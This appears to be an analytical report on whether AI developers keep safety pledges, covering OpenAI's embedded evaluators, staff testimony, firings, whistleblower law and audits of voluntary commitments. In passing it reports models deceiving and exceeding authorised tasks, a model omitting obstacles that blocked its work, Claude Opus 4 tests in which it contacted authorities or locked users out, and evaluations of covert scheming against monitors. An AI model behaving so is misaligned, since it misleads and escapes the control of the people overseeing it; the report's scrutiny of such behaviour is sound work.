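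Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. It consists of four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

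Those terms don't require employee-like access. An auditor could satisfy them by reviewing documents the company chose and reporting only to its directors. The accord also had no deadlines at first. In early December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

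When OpenAI launched its programme for embedded evaluators on November 16, it presented this as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge of September 12. A company that has made two overlapping promises can report keeping the easier one, so the omission is some evidence that OpenAI no longer wanted to be judged by Altman's harder pledge.

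### What the evaluators agreed to

OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a different task. Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

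The assignments are short. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay from early December, followed by a fuller assessment in early 2027 whose details are not yet final.

Within those limits, the evaluators will see much more than outsiders normally do. METR may set its own priorities within the training run and sample different versions of the model. Transluce will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and may read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also had to approve the people Transluce sent, and could screen them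 for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo's evaluators may talk to. If any other employee approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who isn't on the list therefore couldn't use this process to warn an evaluator without her managers knowing. OpenAI responds that evaluators may ask to talk to people who aren't on the list.

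Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were incomplete, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The refusal would itself be informative, because OpenAI would have less reason to refuse if the engineer was wrong and it could correct her.

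The publication rules let the evaluators control their conclusions but not all their evidence. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups may explain how redactions affected their work. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the public has no other way to examine those models.

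If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first talks to its contact at the company. It can then go to the executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. It is separate from the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance, and no outside arbitrator can overrule a refusal. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, which makes it easier to complain.

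### Whether the programme meets the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said Altman's phrase was "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

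Ahmad said that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has practical reasons to start small, since an outsider inside a developer's systems could leak a model or a security flaw, and neither side has much experience with the arrangement. But Altman could have foreseen these difficulties when he made his promise on September 12, and he did not qualify it to allow for them.

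A defender of OpenAI could add that employees don't see everything either. Large companies restrict sensitive material to the people who need it, and an evaluator who reads an unreleased model's reasoning may see more than an employee in sales. This is a fair point about documents and models, but it doesn't explain the restrictions on conversation, because an employee can normally ask a colleague what went wrong last week without the company's approval.

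The most persuasive evidence is Transluce's own statement, three days before OpenAI's announcement, that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce had good reason to describe the arrangement generously, because it was about to move into OpenAI's offices and hoped to return in 2027 with broader access. The admission also made its own pilot look less impressive. Korbak may have had a grudge, but he also knew the subject well as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. His motives matter less because Transluce's description agrees with his complaint.

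OpenAI hasn't yet given evaluators what Altman promised, but he set no date, so it is harder to say whether the company has broken the promise. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and the planned return of Transluce supports that description. But the company moved from a specific promise to a vaguer one in ten days, and then measured its programme against a different commitment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. The small start will look like caution if OpenAI gives the evaluators Slack accounts and lets them talk freely to staff in 2027, but renewing the present terms would show that Korbak was right.

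### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

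Developers often say that they won't release a model that fails their safety standards. This time OpenAI said so about a particular model and gave up a planned release, so its actions matched its words at some sacrifice to the company. The setback was limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that the successor scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

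Safety may not have been the only motive. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach and was due at the White House the next day. Suppose a company that takes its alignment standards seriously would shelve such a model 80% of the time, and one that cares only about revenue would normally do so 20% of the time. The decision would then favor the first kind of company by a likelihood ratio of 4. If the scrutiny raised the second kind's chance of shelving the model to 40%, the ratio would fall to 2. The decision would still be better evidence than a general statement that safety comes first, which both kinds of company would make.

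The case also depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. The company set the standards, ran the tests and judged the results. If it had released the model without disclosing the failed tests, outsiders might not have noticed a problem for months.

### Why some failures are easier to detect

| | Computing power | Evaluators' access | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | "Employee-like access" | The model fell short of company standards |
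| Speaker | The company, in a post signed by the two team leaders | The chief executive | The safety chief |
| Channel | OpenAI's website | Altman's account on X | Press reports |
| Deadline | Four years, with no stages | None | A release planned for October |
| Means of checking | Internal computing budgets | Terms that the evaluators publish | Whether the model comes out |
| Result | Sources say OpenAI never came close | Much narrower access after nine weeks | No release; a successor in November |

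The 20% figure was much harder to check than "employee-like access", although it looks more precise. To check it, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, how much the team used and when each part was due. Almost everyone knows roughly what an employee can do, so when Von Arx learned that the evaluators had no Slack access and could talk only to approved colleagues, she could explain the shortfall in a sentence.

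It also mattered who was supposed to benefit from each pledge. The Superalignment team worked for OpenAI, so its members risked their jobs or their shares by complaining publicly, and ten months passed before the full story came out. The evaluators belong to other organisations and had negotiated the right to describe their terms. Transluce published its terms before the programme began. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of its agreement. They make it difficult for OpenAI to exaggerate the access it has given evaluators, although they don't increase that access.

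A rival's promise can also help clarify what a company has pledged. Amodei had described in some detail what evaluators would be able to do and publish at Anthropic, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, so critics could use Anthropic's terms to interpret his short post. Nobody else had made a pledge like OpenAI's on computing power, so its team had no comparable arrangement to point to.

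Both pledges would have been easy to improve. OpenAI could have promised the Superalignment team at least 5% of its July 2023 computing capacity every year, with an outside accountant publishing the figure each quarter. Altman could have promised that by December 1 at least ten evaluators would have the same account access and freedom to talk as a newly hired researcher. Everyone could then have seen when OpenAI fell short, and the company could still have explained why.

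A promise can be easy to check and still be worth very little. Anyone will be able to find out whether OpenAI has hired an external auditor by December 31. But OpenAI could meet that deadline with an auditor who sees only a few documents, while Transluce could learn far more in six weeks without counting as a hired auditor.

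## What staff warnings, open letters and resignations reveal

People who knew OpenAI's Superalignment team told reporters that the company had kept it short of computing power, which is how outsiders found out. None of them could have made the company provide more. An employee needs authority to make promises for her employer, but she can be a good witness without it if she knows the facts and is honest.

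An employee's testimony is strong when she saw the events herself and describes them precisely enough for someone to prove her wrong. It is stronger still if speaking out hurts her, or if colleagues who learned of the events separately agree with her. But every employee sees only part of a company. She may also be angry with her managers, or own shares whose value depends on what the public believes.

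Staff who speak up are also an unusual sample of employees. OpenAI has about 10,000 employees. If one in a thousand left each year with a public complaint, there would be ten complaints a year, even if everyone else admired the company's safety work. Outsiders therefore learn more from the content of the complaints than from their number.

### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever, his co-lead on the Superalignment team. He explained why on X. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes his claim that the team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

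Leike's claim about computing power was better evidence than his remark about culture. He knew what the team had asked for and what it had received, and the people who talked to Fortune gave much the same account. His remark about culture was the judgement of someone who had lost an argument over resources, and a product manager who watched the same decisions might have called them sensible. Leike acknowledged that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for "quite some time". Later that month he joined Anthropic, which stood to gain if OpenAI looked careless.

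Sutskever, by contrast, wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most economically valuable work. Two leaders of the same team had apparently reached opposite conclusions within a week, but OpenAI's exit terms gave departing staff a strong reason to be polite about the company.

### The non-disparagement terms

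On the day Leike explained his resignation, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and forbade them from revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, even though his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

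Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that were hard to reconcile with these accounts. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. The papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel the equity or stop people from selling it. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that they had to agree to a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

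Nobody appears to have shown that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's vested equity for refusing to sign, so Altman's account of what the company did has held up better than his account of what he knew. His signature still doesn't prove that he read every clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement promise unless it was mutual.

Kokotajlo had shown that he would give up a lot for the freedom to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere but not that he could see more of the company. In August 2024 he said that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Reporters could check that claim against a list of names, and the article names ten people who had left. He was less sure why they had gone, and could not speak for all of them. He also said that some of those who remained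 had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

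### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, speaking up had become much easier, at least on one subject. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

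The signers asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

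Andrew Trask counted the names on the first evening and compared them with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn is a rough guide to a company's size, and the Google figure clearly leaves out most of the company. The number of OpenAI signers later rose to 394, which would be 3.8% of the same headcount.

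Anthropic's larger share doesn't show that its staff were three times as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter along with several of his co-founders, so an employee there could sign without annoying him and might even have pleased him. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed too, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatures also weren't independent, since people could see who else had signed. And someone who hadn't signed by the first evening may not have heard about the letter.

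The senior signatures are more informative than the total number. These signatories see the results of automated research before almost anyone else, and they agreed that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research". They may have been wrong, and the claim also makes their employers' technology look good. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls the frontier developers "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. A company that only wanted to advertise its models could do so without asking the government for a way to slow them down, although it might welcome rules that also restrained its rivals.

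The signers agreed on less than their number suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether or when one would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, accused the drafters of playing down the danger. He objected, for instance, to the opening claim that AI could create a dramatically better future. Mowshowitz thinks the vague wording was worth accepting to get so many signatures. If so, the text reflects the minimum that the signers believed, and many were probably more worried than it suggests.

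The letter committed no company to anything. In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to" do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As evidence about company policy, the passage on competitive pressure suggests that developers would be reluctant to pause alone. Anthropic did delay its own training in November, but the letter gave outsiders no reason to count on that.

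### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿. Given these roles, few people were better placed to know how OpenAI's written rules worked in practice.

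Robinson argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He wanted developers to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company was not reaching "the level of care that I believe is needed" (quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026)).

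Robinson was mostly interpreting events, not disclosing new facts. One of his main examples, the Hugging Face breach, was already public, and another insider could have looked at the same facts and thought the level of care adequate. But Robinson had drafted OpenAI's rules, and his argument that the problem went deeper than rules makes his own work look less useful. His kind words about his colleagues also make a personal grudge less likely. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

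Some readers demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. The request is fair, but the answer wouldn't always count against the speaker. Someone who still holds shares would lose money if her warning lowered their value. Speaking costs her less if she has already sold them and can afford to speak, but she may still be right.

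### Sincere or accurate

Giving up a job is good evidence that a speaker believes what she is saying, but she can still be wrong. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, lost his job over a claim that few experts accepted. In June 2022 he told *The Washington Post* that LaMDA, a chatbot system he had been testing for discriminatory language, was sentient, and he published transcripts of his conversations with it. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, said its ethicists and technologists had found no support for his claim, and dismissed him in July.

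Google had an interest in denying Lemoine's claim that LaMDA had feelings, but most outside researchers rejected it too. A system trained on human writing can produce moving sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any, so the transcripts were very weak evidence. Lemoine was a reliable witness to what LaMDA wrote, but his access gave him no special way of telling whether it felt anything, and he said his conclusion rested on his religious beliefs.

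Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had better evidence but left out too much of it. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, he wrote on X that if the model thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of the relevant systems. Many readers concluded that Anthropic had built a product that would report its customers.

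Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context. He explained that the behaviour appeared in tests with "unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions" and was not possible in normal use.

Anthropic had described the same behaviour in the model's official safety report, saying it occurred when the user was engaged in serious wrongdoing, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". It also said that Opus 4 did this more readily than earlier models, and advised customers to be careful with such instructions. Bowman's first post was therefore too alarming, but his correction was slightly too reassuring. A customer could supply similar tools and instructions without meaning to run a test. The official report was more accurate than either post, and anyone who saw the first post could have checked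 it against the report.

### The dismissals of October 2026

No such document exists for OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which *The Wall Street Journal* first reported on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had both taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Korbak as METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

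A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They urged the company to admit outside evaluators as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also gave their version of the dismissals, which the table compares with OpenAI's. Their version comes from their letter and posts. OpenAI's comes from its statements to NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

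| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did contact with outside groups cost them their jobs? | Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group |
| Did they mishandle information? | Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking to the press | An investigation found that they had broken clear policies more than once |
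| Why could Wang read an executive's email? | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | No public explanation |
| Did OpenAI punish them for raising concerns? | Balesni calls the firings "pretextual" | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |
| Will evaluators still get access? | They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to limit it | It remains committed to outside evaluators and agrees with the letter's recommendations |

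The researchers gave the more specific account, and OpenAI could disprove parts of it if they were false. Email logs would show when Wang opened the message, and IT records would show whether she had asked to lose access. OpenAI has spoken mostly of policies and trust, but employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, so OpenAI's vagueness is only weak evidence against it. The researchers have reputations to protect. They also concede that rules for the investigation were still changing while Korbak was working on it, so he could have broken one in good faith.

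Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step.

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Early in 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false", and said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised (CNN, 2026).

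These cases may look like a pattern because journalists are much more likely to report the firing of a safety researcher than that of a salesman who forwarded a file he shouldn't have. To tell whether OpenAI treats critics more harshly, an outsider would need to know what happened to other employees who broke the same rules.

Later events partly tested the researchers' fears that OpenAI would end its work with METR or give outside auditors much more limited access. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four evaluators, so the worst did not happen. But the evaluators got much less access than Altman had promised.

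### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act.

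The act protects an employee only if she reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

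SB 53 would not protect a salesperson who noticed that a filter was off, or a contractor who tested it. It also doesn't protect anyone for talking to a newspaper or an outside evaluator, or for posting on X. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of the law to the authorities or their employer, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. Korbak, Wang and Balesni may well have held jobs that SB 53 covers, but conversations with METR would not count as protected reports, and their letter does not say that OpenAI fired them for reporting a violation of the act.

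The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in two respects. It also covers contractors and former workers, and it can protect someone who goes public, for example if she reported the breach first and nobody took appropriate action.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Gaps in legal protection affect what outsiders can learn from employees' silence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Tarn Labs has a serious safety problem. If staff can speak freely, the chance that someone will complain in public is 60% when the problem is real and 10% when it isn't. Hearing no complaint should then lower the outsider's estimate from 50% to 31%.

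Now suppose Tarn threatens to cancel the shares of anyone who criticises it, and people become a tenth as likely to speak in either case. The chances of a complaint fall to 6% and 1%. Silence now lowers the estimate only to 49%, so it offers almost no reassurance. A complaint would still raise it to 86%, just as it would without the threat. If the threat deters people with flimsy complaints more than people with serious ones, a complaint becomes even stronger evidence.

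Employees' silence can therefore reassure outsiders only if the company makes it safe to speak. OpenAI removed one obstacle when it dropped the non-disparagement terms, but its staff have since seen three colleagues lose their jobs amid a dispute over their contacts with outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, many employees will probably be more careful about what they say to evaluators and reporters, so outsiders should not take their silence as a sign that all is well.

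## Audits of whether AI developers keep written commitments

Complaints from staff show which promises were broken, but not how many a company kept. An outsider would need to know how often companies keep their official commitments before judging whether employees' statements are more or less reliable than official ones. According to the best available figure, by the end of 2024 sixteen companies had publicly documented about half of what they promised the White House. That figure mostly measures what companies disclose, and nobody appears to have calculated a similar one for promises by individual employees.

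### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses and publishing reports on new models. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

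Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

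The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple came last with four (13.3%). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, part of the score reflects things companies would have done anyway.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17% in Wang and colleagues' abstract or the 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because the results table gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among 11 companies with zero. Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, so a zero here is poor evidence that a company's security is bad.

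### What a score of 53% means

Companies got no credit for actions they published no evidence of, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. An average of 53% could mean that companies kept just over half of their commitments and documented all of those, or that they kept 80% and documented two-thirds of those.

Other features of the method raised the scores. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them make no models that produce either. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that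 secretly broke a promise could still get the point. The true share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

The result also depends on what counts as one commitment. If a company must earn every point under a commitment to keep it, the results table shows 24 kept commitments out of a possible 128, or 19%. Fourteen of those 24 concern labelling. This standard is harsh, since a company fails it by leaving one topic out of an otherwise thorough report, but it uses the same data.

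Much of the scorers' initial disagreement came from vague wording. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", and the researchers had to decide how much work was enough. The rubric also leaves out promises made elsewhere. OpenAI came first even though, according to people who knew its Superalignment team, it never delivered the computing power it had pledged.

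### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The text lets their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes in public.

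The promise to publish a framework is easy to check. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Fewer met the deadline. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. The Midas Project (2025) reported shortly after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta and Mistral, had failed to fulfil at least one part of the promise.

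A published framework may still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks using criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would score 54%. The researchers graded the text, not whether companies follow it, and found much of the wording too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

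Nobody appears to have published a full audit of the Seoul commitments in 2026. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but this doesn't produce a public score of their compliance.

### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

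Anthropic got a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are for safety practice in general, not for keeping promises. A company that made no commitments and did nothing about safety would fail without having broken a promise. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against developing superintelligence. The grades therefore depend slightly on whether a company cooperates with the institute and shares its aims. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official accounts are true.

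The reviewers did conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. A count of broken promises could leave out these changes, because a company that withdraws a promise before it falls due never breaks it. When the newsletter Obsolete asked in May 2025 about Anthropic's dropped commitment to define ASL-4 early, a spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An auditor would record a broken promise in that case only by using the 2023 text instead of the current one.

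An auditor working inside a company could examine its conduct as well as its publications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors could in principle provide such assessment if they get enough access and publish what they find.

### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

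In 2025 critics accused Google of breaking both sets of commitments by releasing the model Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report. Google and its critics disagreed more about when a model counts as released than about what had happened.

Google had promised the White House reports, including the results of safety tests, for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The version Google signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, since Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). In Seoul, Google had agreed to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, to report publicly on the model's capabilities and limitations, and, in paragraph VIII, to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments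 take part in assessing the risks. Neither text defines a release or a deployment, or sets a deadline for the report.

The table draws on TIME and on a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google released the model as "experimental", with no safety report. Within days it offered the model to all its free users |
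| April 3 | Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said the report would come with the production launch |
| April 16 | Google relabelled the model a "preview" and published a short report with a brief section on safety |
| April 28 | Google published a 17-page version with test results, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them |
| August 29 | PauseAI published a letter of complaint from 60 British parliamentarians |

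In PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, the parliamentarians called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups test each model and when.

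According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google had already said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments. In August a spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had given the model to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, only after releasing it on March 25.

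If deployment means the first public access, the first report came 22 days late and the detailed results 34 days late, and the British government had no chance to test the model beforehand. If deployment means the production launch, the first report was early, because Google was still calling the model a preview, and the British government may have received the model in time. Google could also argue that, without a deadline, a report at any date was enough.

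The parliamentarians had the better definition. Doshi said experimental releases let Google collect feedback from a limited group, but this one went to hundreds of millions of people. If a company could postpone its duties by calling a model experimental, it could do so for every model. A report published after people start using a model also can't help them decide whether to use it.

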